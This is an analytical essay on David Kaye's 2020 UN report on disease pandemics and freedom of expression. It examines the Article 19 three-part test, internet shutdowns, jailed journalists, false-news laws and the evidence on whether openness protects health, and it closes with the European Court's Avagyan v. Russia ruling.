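# David Kaye's 2020 UN report on disease pandemics and freedom of expression

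## The report and the legal test it applies

David Kaye's *Disease pandemics and the freedom of opinion and expression* (2020) is a 19-page report to the UN Human Rights Council about censorship, public information and surveillance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kaye was the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression from 2014 until 31 July 2020, and this was his last report to the Council. He argues that the ordinary human rights limits on censorship still apply during a pandemic, and that people protect their health better when information moves freely.

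A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected member states, to report on one subject. Kaye explained at a press conference of the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2020) that the holder of his post reports to the Council each spring and to the General Assembly each autumn. The expert can document abuses, interpret treaties and urge governments to change course, but the advice is not legally binding. Any legal force Kaye's conclusions have comes from the treaties he applies. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, later took up his reasoning.

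Kaye had planned to devote this last report to worldwide trends in legislation on expression, but he changed the subject when the pandemic came. He dated the new report 23 April 2020 and presented it to the Council on 10 July. The two subjects turned out to be closely related. At an OHCHR press conference on 13 July, Kaye told reporters that many of the tactics governments were using against journalists and internet users were years old.

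### What Kaye claims

Kaye saw two possible outcomes of the crisis. Governments could learn that censorship damages health as well as liberty, and human rights protections could grow stronger. Or governments could gather power while the public was distracted, making the virus "a pathogen of repression". He feared that too many would do the latter, partly because the virus had emerged in places where officials already censored the press and disparaged scientists.

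Kaye bases this warning on the claim that people cannot protect themselves from a disease when they no longer trust their sources, when the authorities withhold information, or when officials themselves spread propaganda. Trust matters because distancing rules depend largely on consent. People accept separation from their families and the loss of their jobs only if they believe that the orders follow from evidence. Kaye calls his claim a premise and doesn't try to prove it with data, which hardly existed in April 2020. His legal argument doesn't depend on it, because governments would have to justify their restrictions even if open information did nothing for health. But if the premise is true, a government that censors in the name of health also undermines its own stated aim, and Kaye relies on that point throughout the report.

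He applies the argument to five subjects: access to information that public authorities hold, access to the internet, the protection of independent media, public health disinformation, and health surveillance. Special Rapporteurs usually close with step-by-step recommendations. Kaye declined to, and wrote "a plea to all Governments" to treat people with dignity and respect. In legal terms, he says, this entails six duties:

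- to be honest with people and give them information in a form they can use, without discrimination;
- to give everyone real access to the means of communication they need to learn about the disease;
- to protect independent media and refrain from interfering with them;
- to equip people to confront and correct disinformation, and to avoid measures that would deter them from sharing important information;
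- to do what is necessary to trace the disease, and no more;
- to ensure accountability, so that no state uses the crisis for unlawful ends unrelated to health.

The first five match Kaye's five subjects in order. Without the recommendations, all six are so general that a government could endorse them and change nothing. The report is more precise in its legal test.

### The health guidance he starts from

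Kaye begins with *Managing Epidemics*, a 2018 handbook in which the World Health Organization (WHO) advised governments to practise risk communication, a two-way exchange with the public that changes as an outbreak develops. Authorities tell people about the threat and how to guard against it. They also find out what people fear, so that they can fit the message to the audience, and listen for rumours and correct them promptly.

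Kaye reads this WHO advice as consistent with human rights law because it aims "at correction, not penalty". That is a fair reading, but WHO had not addressed penalties at all, as he acknowledges later in the report. He lists other questions that the advice leaves open: how much a state must do to educate the public and to give health workers access to research from abroad; how much of what the authorities know the public may see; whether a state may ensure that people receive only officially approved information, or restrict what the media report about the disease; and what kinds of surveillance should cause alarm, and what should constrain them. The authorities also can't correct rumours unless they know the truth, and early in an epidemic they often don't. Kaye told the OHCHR press conference that public health experts had sometimes been wrong about how the disease spread, and that governments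 therefore had to be frank about their uncertainty.

WHO's member states have since written part of the advice into binding law. The International Health Regulations are the main international rules on outbreaks that may cross borders. Kaye had cited the 2005 version's requirement that states carry out the rules with full respect for human rights. In the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), member states kept that requirement and expanded the list of capacities that every country must build and maintain, which now includes "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation". According to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 states parties.

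"Addressing" can mean publishing a correction or jailing the person who made the mistake. The amendments do not prescribe a method, and they define neither misinformation (false information, whatever the intent) nor disinformation (false information spread by someone who knows, or has reason to know, that it is false). So the gap that Kaye found in the handbook is now in the treaty text. If a government cited the new wording as a licence to censor, Kaye could point to another article, which the World Health Assembly left unchanged. It provides that the Regulations do not affect a state's duties under other international agreements, so a state that has joined the Covenant, the treaty on which Kaye relies, must still satisfy its limits on restricting speech.

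The United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025. In a joint statement published that day by the US health department (HHS), Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave national sovereignty as a main reason. They also called the terminology vague and objected to capabilities for controlling public health information as "potentially stifling valuable scientific debate". In the accompanying press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), Kennedy warned of "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship", and HHS added that the amendments would let WHO order lockdowns. Lawrence Gostin, a lawyer who helped WHO draft the Regulations, called Kennedy's account false in a post that Health Policy Watch reproduced. He wrote that the rules promote accurate information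 and protect civil liberties.

The official text contradicts the department on lockdowns, since the World Health Assembly defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The objection about speech is stronger because the text does create a duty to address misinformation, and its wording is loose. But the duty falls on national governments, and the danger is that one of them will use it as a pretext for restricting speech. The United States later left WHO on 22 January 2026, as Rubio and Kennedy announced in *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* (2026).

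### Article 19 and the three-part test

Kaye turns to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (the Covenant) for the questions that WHO left open. The first paragraph of article 19 gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference, without exception. The second gives everyone the freedom "to seek, receive and impart" information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and through any medium. The third sets the conditions under which a state may restrict that freedom.

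Article 19(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information, so it gives rights to audiences as well as speakers. At the OHCHR press conference, Kaye contrasted this with a tendency he saw in the United States to think of free expression as the speaker's right alone. A patient who wants infection figures has a claim under article 19, and so does a doctor looking for case reports from another country. Kaye supports the doctor's claim with the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress.

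Under the conditions in the third paragraph, which lawyers call the three-part test, a restriction must rest on clear law, serve one of the listed aims, and be necessary and proportionate. Kaye takes most of the detail from the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). The Committee, which is separate from the Human Rights Council, consists of independent experts who monitor the Covenant. Its general comments are the leading interpretation of the treaty, though they do not formally bind states.

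To see how the test works, suppose a government makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to publish "alarming" news about an epidemic. A nurse then posts that her hospital has two days of oxygen left.

The rule fails the test because it is unclear. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, a law must be clear enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion. "Alarming" describes how readers react, so the nurse can't know before she posts whether she is committing a crime. The word also covers true statements as well as false ones. Kaye writes that vague laws like this let the authorities violate rights while "disingenuously claiming adherence to the law". If the government instead banned anyone from publishing figures on hospital supplies without the ministry's approval, the nurse would know what was forbidden, but the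 rule would still have to pass the rest of the test.

A restriction must serve an aim listed in article 19 (3): the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Kaye assumes for the sake of argument that governments' pandemic restrictions are meant to protect health. In real cases, that assumption may not hold. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state may apply a restriction only for the purpose for which it was adopted. If prosecutors ignore a hundred posts about supplies and charge only the nurse whose post embarrassed the minister, they cannot justify the charge by citing the statute's stated aim of protecting public health.

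Most of the argument concerns the next requirement, necessity. The government must show "a direct and immediate connection" between the nurse's particular post and the threat the government fears. A general worry about panic is not enough, but evidence that the post was about to send a crowd to the hospital gates might be. Kaye also cites the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *The Sunday Times v. the United Kingdom* (1979) that "necessary" means more than "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable".

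This requirement suits the nurse's case better than some others. A single false post about a vaccine may persuade nobody, but ten thousand could lower the vaccination rate, and no prosecutor could tie that drop directly and immediately to any one author. Someone who thinks this kind of harm is the main danger will find the test too strict. Kaye could reply that a government can respond with measures aimed at the whole public, such as better information, and has no need to punish individuals. At the OHCHR press conference he did ask what disinformation "at scale" does to people's right to receive information, but this was in a discussion of what Twitter should do, not what the state may punish.

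Even with a proven link, the government must choose the least intrusive means that would work, and the harm it does must be proportionate to the interest it protects. If the ministry could calm people by publishing the true oxygen figures and explaining when the next delivery will arrive, it may not prosecute. Kaye also counts the effect on third parties, here the patients who would have gone to another hospital had they read the post. The UN Human Rights Committee applies the same standard to the officials and judges who enforce a law as to the legislators who wrote it, so a sentence can be disproportionate even if the statute is sound.

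States sometimes pass the necessity test. The UN Human Rights Committee mentions a Canadian teacher who had published hostile material about a religious community. Moving the teacher to a post outside the classroom was necessary to protect children of that faith in the school district. A ban on commercial advertising in one language, meant to protect speakers of another, fails the test if the state could have protected them without restricting expression.

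The state bears the burden of proof throughout the test. A nurse whose post is restricted, for example, need not show that it was harmless. Early in an epidemic, when evidence is scarce, the side that has to prove its case will often lose. The UN Human Rights Committee also refuses to grant governments a "margin of appreciation", the latitude that the European Court of Human Rights gives national authorities to judge what their circumstances require. Kaye adopts that court's strict definition of "necessary" without its deference to governments, which makes his test harder for states to meet than the one in European case law.

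### Why an emergency does not suspend the test

The Covenant allows derogation, the formal and temporary suspension of some treaty duties, when a declared public emergency threatens the life of the nation. States cannot suspend freedom of opinion, because the UN Human Rights Committee holds that doing so can never become necessary. Freedom of expression has no such absolute protection. Kaye accepts that states have the power to suspend it, but advises that they "should" avoid derogating from any part of article 19.

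He gives two reasons. First, people need information both to form opinions and to fight the disease, so suspending the right would hurt the response to the emergency. Second, article 19 (3) already lists public health as a ground for restricting expression, so a government can adopt a necessary and proportionate measure without suspending anything. Even if a government did derogate, article 4 of the Covenant would require its emergency measures to be temporary, non-discriminatory and no broader than the situation strictly requires. If the government in the invented case derogated to keep its ban on oxygen supply figures, it would still have to explain why the emergency required the ban.

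## Public information, internet access and the press

In the hypothetical case of the nurse, the ministry was in the wrong before it charged anyone, because it should have published the oxygen figures. The UN Human Rights Committee reads article 19 as giving people a right to information that public bodies hold, whatever its form, source or date. Kaye discusses this right first of his five subjects, before internet access and the press, through which most people exercise it.

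### What governments must publish

Kaye says that governments must release information of public interest without waiting for a request, in language non-specialists can follow. When someone requests unpublished information, the authority must release it unless it can show that refusing passes the three-part test. In a 2004 joint declaration, UN and regional experts had already called for publication without a request. Kaye adds that a threat to public health strengthens the case for open government.

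Kaye also adopts the WHO handbook's advice that authorities should tell people what they are doing about the outbreak and whether it is working. Governments have an incentive to withhold this information, since it exposes their failures.

Officials who withhold figures often say they want to prevent panic. Kaye accepts that this worry can be legitimate but doubts that silence is the only remedy, because a government can publish the figures with context. That would work for the nurse's hospital if more oxygen were on its way, but less well if none were coming. Kaye would still let a government withhold information "on the narrowest grounds", but he gives no example of a figure that would qualify, so it is unclear whether the hospital's figure would if no oxygen were coming.

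Kaye is more lenient about delays in providing information. India's Central Information Commission, which oversees the country's right-to-information system, closed for 21 days from 25 March 2020. Its commissioners worked from home, postponed scheduled hearings and offered to hear urgent matters by audio conference. Kaye says that temporary disruptions when staff cannot meet generally don't violate article 19, as long as they are necessary to protect health and officials don't use them as an excuse to stop work they could still do. He also warns that distancing rules might last or return, and that governments should prepare to handle requests under them. A three-week closure would therefore be harder to excuse a year into a pandemic than at its start.

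When Kaye presented his report to the Human Rights Council, speakers complained that many governments had stopped health workers from talking publicly about the national response, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Holds Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur*. Kaye's report deals with such restrictions only briefly, in a sentence that extends the protection of journalists to their sources and to whistle-blowers.

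### Internet shutdowns

Publishing figures online does not help people whose government has cut their connection. An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access or online services by a government or on its behalf. Kaye writes that shutdowns "invariably fail to meet the standard of necessity". They block everyone in an area, including people who have said nothing dangerous, and cut off essential services that have moved online. During a pandemic they also endanger people outside the area, who may catch the disease from someone who never received health advice.

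An absolute rule against internet shutdowns fits awkwardly with a test that depends on the facts of each restriction. Kaye could argue that the rule follows from the test, because a government must connect particular speech to a particular threat and can't do that when it blocks all speech. But this defence covers only total blackouts. "Shutdown" can also mean blocking one messaging app or cutting access in one district for a few hours, and a government could at least try to justify those measures. Kaye also cites a 2015 joint declaration on conflict situations, in which UN and regional experts put online filtering among the measures that "can never be justified". Taken literally, that would forbid blocking a single website that sells poison as a cure. The Human Rights Council was more careful in the resolution that Kaye quotes, condemning disruptions "in violation of international human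 rights law", which leaves open the possibility that some are lawful.

The shutdown in Kashmir is the strongest example in favor of Kaye's rule. India cut communications there in August 2019, when it revoked the region's autonomy, and Kaye and other UN experts called the cut "a form of collective punishment". In January 2020 the Supreme Court of India ruled that the government must periodically justify its restrictions, but this case-by-case method did not restore normal service. According to Kaye, people in Kashmir could still reach only a limited set of sites in April, at extremely low speeds, and health workers said they struggled to get basic information about the virus. In July he urged India to keep the internet open in Kashmir and to let his successor visit, according to UN Geneva. India restored high-speed mobile service across the territory only in February 2021, about 18 months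 after the shutdown began and nearly a year into the pandemic.

Russia is a harder test of Kaye's absolute rule against internet shutdowns. In 2025 its government cut connections hundreds or even thousands of times, in almost every region, and justified most of the cuts as a defence against drones. *When repression meets resistance*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, disputes this, arguing that drones don't strictly need mobile internet and that many of the cuts came in places that had seen no drone attacks. If so, those cuts fail the ordinary test even without an absolute rule. But if a drone really were steering by the mobile network and an hour's cut would stop it, few people would accept that the cut was unlawful. Kaye's rule is more convincing as a very strong presumption, backed by the observation that courts usually rule after the damage is done.

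Internet shutdowns have probably become more common since Kaye wrote, though the figures make this look more certain than it is. He cited almost 200 in 2018, nearly two thirds of them in India, using a count that Access Now keeps with a coalition of other groups. Rosson and Anthonio's *Rising repression meets global resistance*, published in March 2026, gives the coalition's total for 2025 as at least 313 in 52 countries, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. India had 65 of the 2025 shutdowns, about half the number Kaye's figures imply for 2018. Taken at face value, the whole increase therefore happened in other countries, and Myanmar alone had 95 shutdowns in 2025.

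The 313 incidents range from nationwide blackouts to blocks on single platforms. They include 14 cases in which someone cut satellite internet and 18 in which the perpetrator was outside the affected country. Conflict triggered 125 of the incidents, and protests triggered another 64. The total does not measure how many people lost access or for how long.

The 2018 and 2025 totals are not strictly comparable, because the coalition has grown from about 70 organisations in 2016 to more than 366 and can now detect shutdowns it would once have missed. It also adds older shutdowns to its records when it learns of them, so the 2018 total may have changed since Kaye quoted it. The 2025 total is too low, because Access Now had catalogued only 20 shutdowns by Russian authorities when it published and was still verifying the rest. The totals from 2023 to 2025 are better evidence of a rise, but the increase,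 from 289 to 313, is modest.

Some institutions have moved towards Kaye's position on internet shutdowns. Bangladesh, which he criticised for cutting off Rohingya refugees' internet access, took steps in 2025 towards outlawing shutdowns. Rosson and Anthonio also cite a West African regional court that declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful.

Kaye wanted governments to expand internet access as well as avoid shutdowns. He cited a figure of more than four billion people without regular internet access in 2020, 90 per cent of them in the developing world. He asked governments to put significant stimulus money into broadband, and to make sure that women and other disadvantaged groups could afford to use it. The three-part test applies only to restrictions, so a poor country can't use it to decide how much to spend on cables when its hospitals also need the money.

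### Reporters at briefings and in prison

Kaye defends journalists mainly for the sake of their audiences. When officials give confusing or contradictory orders, a reporter at a briefing can ask which one applies. He therefore wants governments to open press conferences to independent outlets as well as state media, treat journalism as essential work where appropriate, and make sure reporters have masks.

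Kaye found that many governments were restricting the press during the pandemic. Police in several parts of the world had detained and questioned people who reported on it. Egypt withdrew the credentials of a *Guardian* journalist in March 2020 over a COVID-19 report that the state information service said fell below journalistic standards. China expelled American reporters the same month. Kaye thought such moves especially harmful in a pandemic, when people in one country need to know what is happening in another. He also asked politicians to stop denigrating the press, and listed earlier attacks on journalists and civil society in the United States, Hungary, Thailand and the Philippines.

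Kaye's most concrete demand was that states free every journalist they held. WHO had warned that prisoners were more vulnerable to the virus than the general public, so unlawful sentences now also put journalists' lives at risk. In the longer term, he wanted states to repeal laws that criminalise journalism, including criminal defamation laws.

States did not comply. Kaye cited a figure of more than 250 jailed journalists from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom organisation. CPJ's latest census, *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive*, lists 330 in jail on 1 December 2025. That is below the record of 384 a year earlier, but nearly a third above Kaye's figure. China held 50, Myanmar 30 and Israel 29. The census covers only those in jail on that date, so it leaves out people such as Mario Guevara, whom the United States detained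 for months and deported before the count. The pandemic cannot explain much of the rise. Reporters who cover politics are the most likely to be imprisoned, and 61 per cent of those in the census faced "anti-state" charges.

Zhang Zhan is one of the journalists whose imprisonment began with COVID-19. Zhang, a former lawyer, went to Wuhan early in 2020 and broadcast what she saw there on WeChat, Twitter and YouTube. Police took her from a guesthouse on 14 May, according to *Prisoners of Conscience Data, Mainland China*, a database kept by Chinese Human Rights Defenders. Kaye had dated his report three weeks earlier. In December a Shanghai court sentenced her to four years for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". During a hunger strike of more than six months, her jailers force-fed her through a tube and tied her hands.

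She served the full term and left prison on 13 May 2024. That August she travelled to Gansu province to help another activist, and police detained her again. This time prosecutors accused her of posting false information that had seriously damaged the country's image. On 19 September 2025, after a four-hour hearing that the authorities closed to diplomats and reporters, the court sentenced her to another four years for the same offence.

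In May 2026 Amnesty International (2026) said that she was on hunger strike, extremely weak and seriously ill with a stomach disease, and that her lawyers had repeatedly tried and failed to see her. According to CHRD, she was in Shanghai Women's Prison in late August. The Chinese rights group 维权网 listed her as still in prison on 30 September, one of 1,608 names that month in its monthly list of political prisoners, *中国大陆在押政治犯、良心犯月度报告* (2026).

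The charge of "picking quarrels" is as vague as the hypothetical ban on "alarming" news, so it would also fail the three-part test. But China signed the Covenant in 1998 and has not ratified it, so article 19 doesn't bind it as a treaty obligation. China jails more journalists than any other country, but Kaye had little to rely on there except his plea.

### Does openness protect health?

The evidence for Kaye's premise about internet shutdowns is mostly testimony like that of the Kashmiri health workers, and the closest measurements come from accidents. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals for which they had data. Of the nearly 1,100 internet-based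 services they examined, 239 had a direct role in patient care.

*When the lights went out* reports that Portuguese hospitals lost phone and internet connections during the April 2025 power cut in Spain and Portugal, and could not coordinate with one another or with the emergency services. The power cut and the software fault both show how much a modern hospital depends on its networks, but we can't infer from either how many patients a government shutdown harms. A power cut disables far more than the internet, and a software fault is weak evidence of what happens when a whole region has slow connections for a year. A government might also exempt hospitals from a shutdown, though that would not help a patient looking for advice at home.

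Researchers have studied trust much more thoroughly. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They estimated infections per person, adjusted them for conditions that governments can't readily change, such as altitude, season and national income, and checked the adjusted rates against 28 possible explanations, one at a time. Higher trust was associated with fewer infections, while official scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with them. If the link is causal, the world would have had 12.9 per cent fewer infections (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8) if trust in government had been at least as high everywhere as in Denmark. The figure for trust between people was 40.3 per cent (24.3 to 51.4).

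The conclusion depends heavily on that "if". Trust between people goes together with low corruption and low inequality, and a study that tests its explanations one at a time can't separate them. Neither kind of trust was associated with the share of infected people who died. Trust between people also had the larger effect, and it is the kind a government can do least about, since publishing hospital figures won't make people trust their neighbours. The researchers also measured trust rather than openness, which is what Kaye's duties concern.

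Kaye assumes that openness produces trust. But Rieger and Wang (2021), in *Trust in Government Actions During the COVID-19 Crisis*, surveyed more than 100,000 people in 57 countries between 20 March and 22 April 2020 and found that media freedom went with lower trust in government. Part of the effect came through harsher judgements of the government's response, as either too weak or too strict, which one would expect if a free press reports failures. Some people living under censorship may also have given the answer they thought safe. Kaye could reply that trust which survives only because nobody hears the bad news is dangerous in an epidemic. That seems right, but the duties he sets out could then lower trust in a badly run country, at least at first, and still be the correct policy.

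Official death counts are uncertain evidence because governments compile them. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* reports that countries with freer media had fewer cases but more deaths, and suggests that these countries may have counted their dead more truthfully. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, examined this possibility by comparing official COVID-19 deaths with excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. After they allowed for differences such as age, income and vaccination, the gap was larger on average in autocracies, which suggests that those governments understated their losses. They also argue that low official figures make the disease look mild, so people take fewer precautions and more of them die. If they are right, this would support Kaye's premise by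 showing how misleading information can lead to deaths.

But the gap is indirect evidence. Excess mortality also includes people who died because hospitals were full or because they were afraid to go, and many poorer countries don't register deaths well enough to calculate it. The two researchers point out that Turkey stopped releasing its total death figures.

Studies disagree on whether freer countries lost fewer people, partly because they count deaths differently. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* links higher democratic quality to lower excess mortality. In *Government Reactions, Citizens' Responses, and COVID-19 around the World*, Reiersen, Romero-Hernández and Adán-González (2022) studied 98 countries and found more COVID-19 deaths where elections were better, but fewer where people trusted the government. Excess mortality is the better measure,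 for the reason Neumayer and Plümper give, and the finding based on it supports Kaye's argument. But democracies also differ from autocracies in many ways other than the free flow of information, including their courts and wealth.

*A Spatial Analysis of COVID-19 in African Countries* comes closer to Kaye's claim because it associates government transparency itself with lower COVID-19 prevalence, but its data are weak. Only four of Africa's 54 countries have death registration and cause-of-death records that meet international standards, so the researchers could not properly check the result against deaths.

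Kaye made a bolder claim to the Human Rights Council in July 2020. According to UN Geneva's summary, he predicted that research would eventually show that disinformation had not taken hold in states that were honest and open with the public. Infection rates and death counts can't test this prediction, because people catch viruses for many reasons besides believing something false. A proper test would compare belief in particular false claims between countries with candid governments and countries without them. It would also have to rule out that candid governments tend to arise where people already trust one another. As Kaye stated it, the prediction would be refuted by a single country with an honest government and a large anti-vaccine movement. The weaker claim that honesty makes disinformation less common is more plausible but much harder to test.

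## False-news laws and official falsehoods

Kaye's belief that honest governments would face less disinformation also shapes his argument about false-news laws, which punish people for publishing or sharing information that the authorities judge false. Most public debate in 2020 was about how states and companies should remove such information or punish the people who spread it, but Kaye begins with the falsehoods that government officials were spreading themselves.

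Kaye relies on a 2017 joint declaration on "fake news" that he issued with the freedom of expression experts of three regional organisations. It says that state actors should not make or spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false, or that show reckless disregard for verifiable information. They should also take care to publish reliable information about public health. Kaye writes that many officials had made reckless claims about where the virus came from, who was to blame, how far it had spread in their own countries and which drugs worked. When such claims turn out to be false, people may also stop believing accurate information from health authorities.

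Kaye names no offenders there, but he did in an interview with Goodman, *A Conversation With U.N. Special Rapporteur David Kaye*. Asked whether President Trump's statements about the pandemic violated the 2017 standard, he answered "No question", citing as examples the claims that the disease was no worse than a bad flu and would disappear in warm weather.

The declaration does not bind states, and Kaye proposes no penalty for an official who lies. He also seems to assume that we can tell when a minister's statement is false, while doubting that the law can safely make the same judgement about everyone else. The two positions are consistent if he is worried about who judges, since a government can jail people whose statements it decides are false and reporters can't.

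### Who decides what is false

Kaye calls disinformation "an extraordinarily elusive concept to define in law". A vague law lets officials decide which statements are lies, which are honest mistakes, and which are true but disliked by the government. The 2017 declaration therefore called on states to abolish general bans on "false news" or "non-objective information". Kaye saw such bans spreading in France, Italy and the United Kingdom as well as in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Russia.

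Later evidence supports Kaye's point about definitions. *Most "Fake News" Legislation Risks Doing More Harm Than Good*, a review by the media research centre CNTI, found that fewer than a quarter of these laws explicitly define "fake news" and that government-controlled bodies often decide what counts.

In the Philippines, for example, a 2020 emergency law made it a crime to spread false information that had no "valid or beneficial effect on the population" and was clearly geared to promote panic or confusion. Police arrested 47 people in less than a month, according to *Philippine crimes of dissent*. They arrested one of them, the artist Maria Victoria Beltran, at midnight and jailed her after she joked online that her city was now the epicentre "in the whole Solar System".

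Kaye's other objection is that punishment deters people from sharing useful information. In March 2020 he and two regional experts warned that criminalising information about the pandemic "may create distrust in institutional information" and delay access to reliable information. His report goes further, concluding that penalties are disproportionate because they fail to suppress falsehoods while silencing people who have something valuable to say. He offers no data to show that penalties fail to suppress falsehoods. The claim that they silence people is easier to support, because there are real cases much like that of the hypothetical nurse. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that between March and June 2020 Egypt detained and charged at least nine medical staff, on counts that included "spreading fake news", after they spoke publicly about shortages of protective equipment and tests.

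South Africa's law is a harder case for Kaye. It applied only to statements intended to deceive about a few subjects, such as how the virus spread, who was infected and what the government was doing (Radu, 2020, *Fighting the ‘Infodemic’*). The maximum prison term was six months. A nurse who believed her oxygen figures would have committed no offence. Kaye nevertheless listed the law among troubling practices in the interview with Goodman, so his objection goes beyond vague drafting. The public seems to lose little when a deliberate liar keeps quiet. Kaye's best reply is that police investigate before anyone has proved intent, and that honest people fear an investigation too.

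Irene Khan, who succeeded Kaye as Special Rapporteur in August 2020, addressed the problem of defining disinformation in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression* (2021). She defined it as false information spread intentionally to cause serious social harm, which leaves out honest mistakes. She would reserve criminal law for the most egregious incitement to violence, hatred or discrimination, rather than let states punish everything that met the definition. This keeps Kaye's position and gives prosecutors a clearer boundary. But a deliberate lie about a vaccine would not be a crime without such incitement, however many people it led to refuse the vaccine.

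### The exception for fake cures

Kaye accepts that states may ban and penalize fraudulent health claims if the restrictions satisfy the three-part test. He writes that consumer protection laws can be vital in a pandemic. He describes "a small industry of hucksters" selling cures, and cites a warning from the US Food and Drug Administration to a company called Colloidal Vitality.

The exception makes legal sense because a seller makes a specific claim about a specific product, a court can examine the evidence for it, and the buyer has lost money. But the distinction is odd, since someone who recommends the same useless product for free can do just as much harm. Kaye says that false medical advice may be among the more dangerous kinds of disinformation, but when nobody is selling anything, he recommends openness, public correction and, in the longer term, education in judging sources. He doesn't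 say whether a state may ever punish a person who knowingly promotes a poisonous cure without profiting from it.

### How many laws, how many arrests

Repealing a false-news law may not end prosecutions. Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act of 2018 punished anyone who knowingly and maliciously created or spread fake news. After a change of government, parliament passed a repeal bill in December 2019. Within months, Kaye writes, the authorities appeared to be using the ordinary penal code to charge people with circulating false information about COVID-19. In March 2021, during a state of emergency, the government issued an ordinance that set a prison term of up to three years for fake news about COVID-19 or the emergency.

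Counts of new laws differ because researchers count different things. Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025), in *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, combined existing databases with searches of news and legislation for 177 countries and territories. They report that 17 countries passed laws specifically against COVID-19 misinformation in 2020, and refer readers to the International Press Institute, a press freedom group whose figure is also 17 (Wiseman, *Rush to pass ‘fake news’ laws during Covid-19*). Radu counted 18 governments that had acted by decree or emergency law by July 2020. Human Rights Watch found at least 24 by February 2021, but its count included rules against contradicting official policy and against false information on public health generally.

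Bradshaw and colleagues looked at new laws and left out prosecutions under older ones, such as those Kaye described in Malaysia. Human Rights Watch used a much wider measure and found that at least 51 governments had arbitrarily arrested, detained or prosecuted critics. It drew on its own research, UN reports, press reports and a tracker run by two legal organisations. Some of those critics had spoken about matters unrelated to the pandemic, and some governments used assembly or counter-terrorism laws, so the total does not measure the use of false-news laws alone.

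There is no reliable worldwide total of arrests. Human Rights Watch collected these national figures for 2020:

| Country | Period | People | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Whole year | More than 17,000 investigated | Central government |
| India | Late March to early May | At least 640 arrested | Authorities across India |
| Turkey | March to May | 510 detained and questioned | Interior Ministry |
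| Russia | March to June | At least 190 prosecuted | Human rights monitors |

Adding these figures together would be a mistake, because an investigation in China and a prosecution in Russia are different things. The figures also don't show how many of the posts were false. For journalists alone, Global Affairs Canada's *Media Freedom and COVID-19* cites an International Press Institute count of 192 cases of arrest or charges worldwide between February and August 2020.

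Legislators have since moved away from Kaye's position. Chesterman (2025), in *Lawful but Awful*, surveyed all 193 UN member states and found laws against false information online in 37 of them in 2016 and 102 in 2023. Poorer and less free countries started the trend, but growth is now steepest in Western states. The survey includes measures aimed at platforms, some of which Kaye might accept. But punishment is still common. The data in Bradshaw and colleagues' study contain 66 provisions for jail and 66 for fines, compared with 32 for removing or correcting content.

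These surveys do not measure whether such laws change what people believe. Chesterman says he studied the texts of laws, not their effectiveness. Radu wrote that many of the measures states had adopted before the pandemic had not proved effective.

Peru's experience does not establish that threatening people with prison reduces fake news. On 8 April 2020 its justice ministry warned that people who spread fake news could go to prison for two to six years, depending on the offence. *The Peru Approach against the COVID-19 Infodemic* describes an apparently dramatic drop in fake news afterwards, but the website that logged false stories had made its last entry on 27 March, 12 days before the warning. Even a real drop in public posts could mean that people had moved their rumours to private messages. Researchers could better test a false-news law by asking people, before and after it came into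 force, whether they believed particular false claims, and comparing their answers with those of people in a similar country that passed no such law.

### Avagyan v. Russia

Mariya Avagyan ran a nail salon in Krasnodar, in southern Russia, and advertised it to her 2,600 Instagram followers. In May 2020 she posted that the region had had no reported coronavirus cases, and told readers to think about why the government "would need this". One person liked the comment, and another replied that there were confirmed cases. Avagyan answered that people were afraid to speak up, and that money could be made by naming coronavirus as the cause of death on certificates.

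A Russian judge fined her the minimum penalty of 30,000 roubles, about 390 euros, for knowingly spreading untrue information. The judge's reason was that she had offered no evidence that the virus was absent from the region.

In *Avagyan v. Russia* (2025), seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the fine violated Avagyan's freedom of expression. They applied article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which sets a test similar to the Covenant's. They reached the conclusions they share with Kaye without citing his report or the Covenant.

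The Court first found that the fine had a legal basis in Russia's code of administrative offences. It postponed deciding whether the provision was clear enough until it had examined how the Russian courts applied it. It accepted that fighting false information about COVID-19 could in principle protect health, and assumed for the sake of argument that Russia had been trying to do so.

The main issue was whether punishing Avagyan was necessary. Under the Russian provision, the courts had to establish that she knew her information was untrue, that it was socially important, that she had presented it as a reliable report, and that it had created a specific risk. They barely examined most of these elements. By requiring her to prove her claim, they turned an offence of deliberate falsehood into "one of strict liability for unproven statements". The Court also found a violation of her right to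 a fair trial, because no prosecutor took part and the judge did the prosecutor's work.

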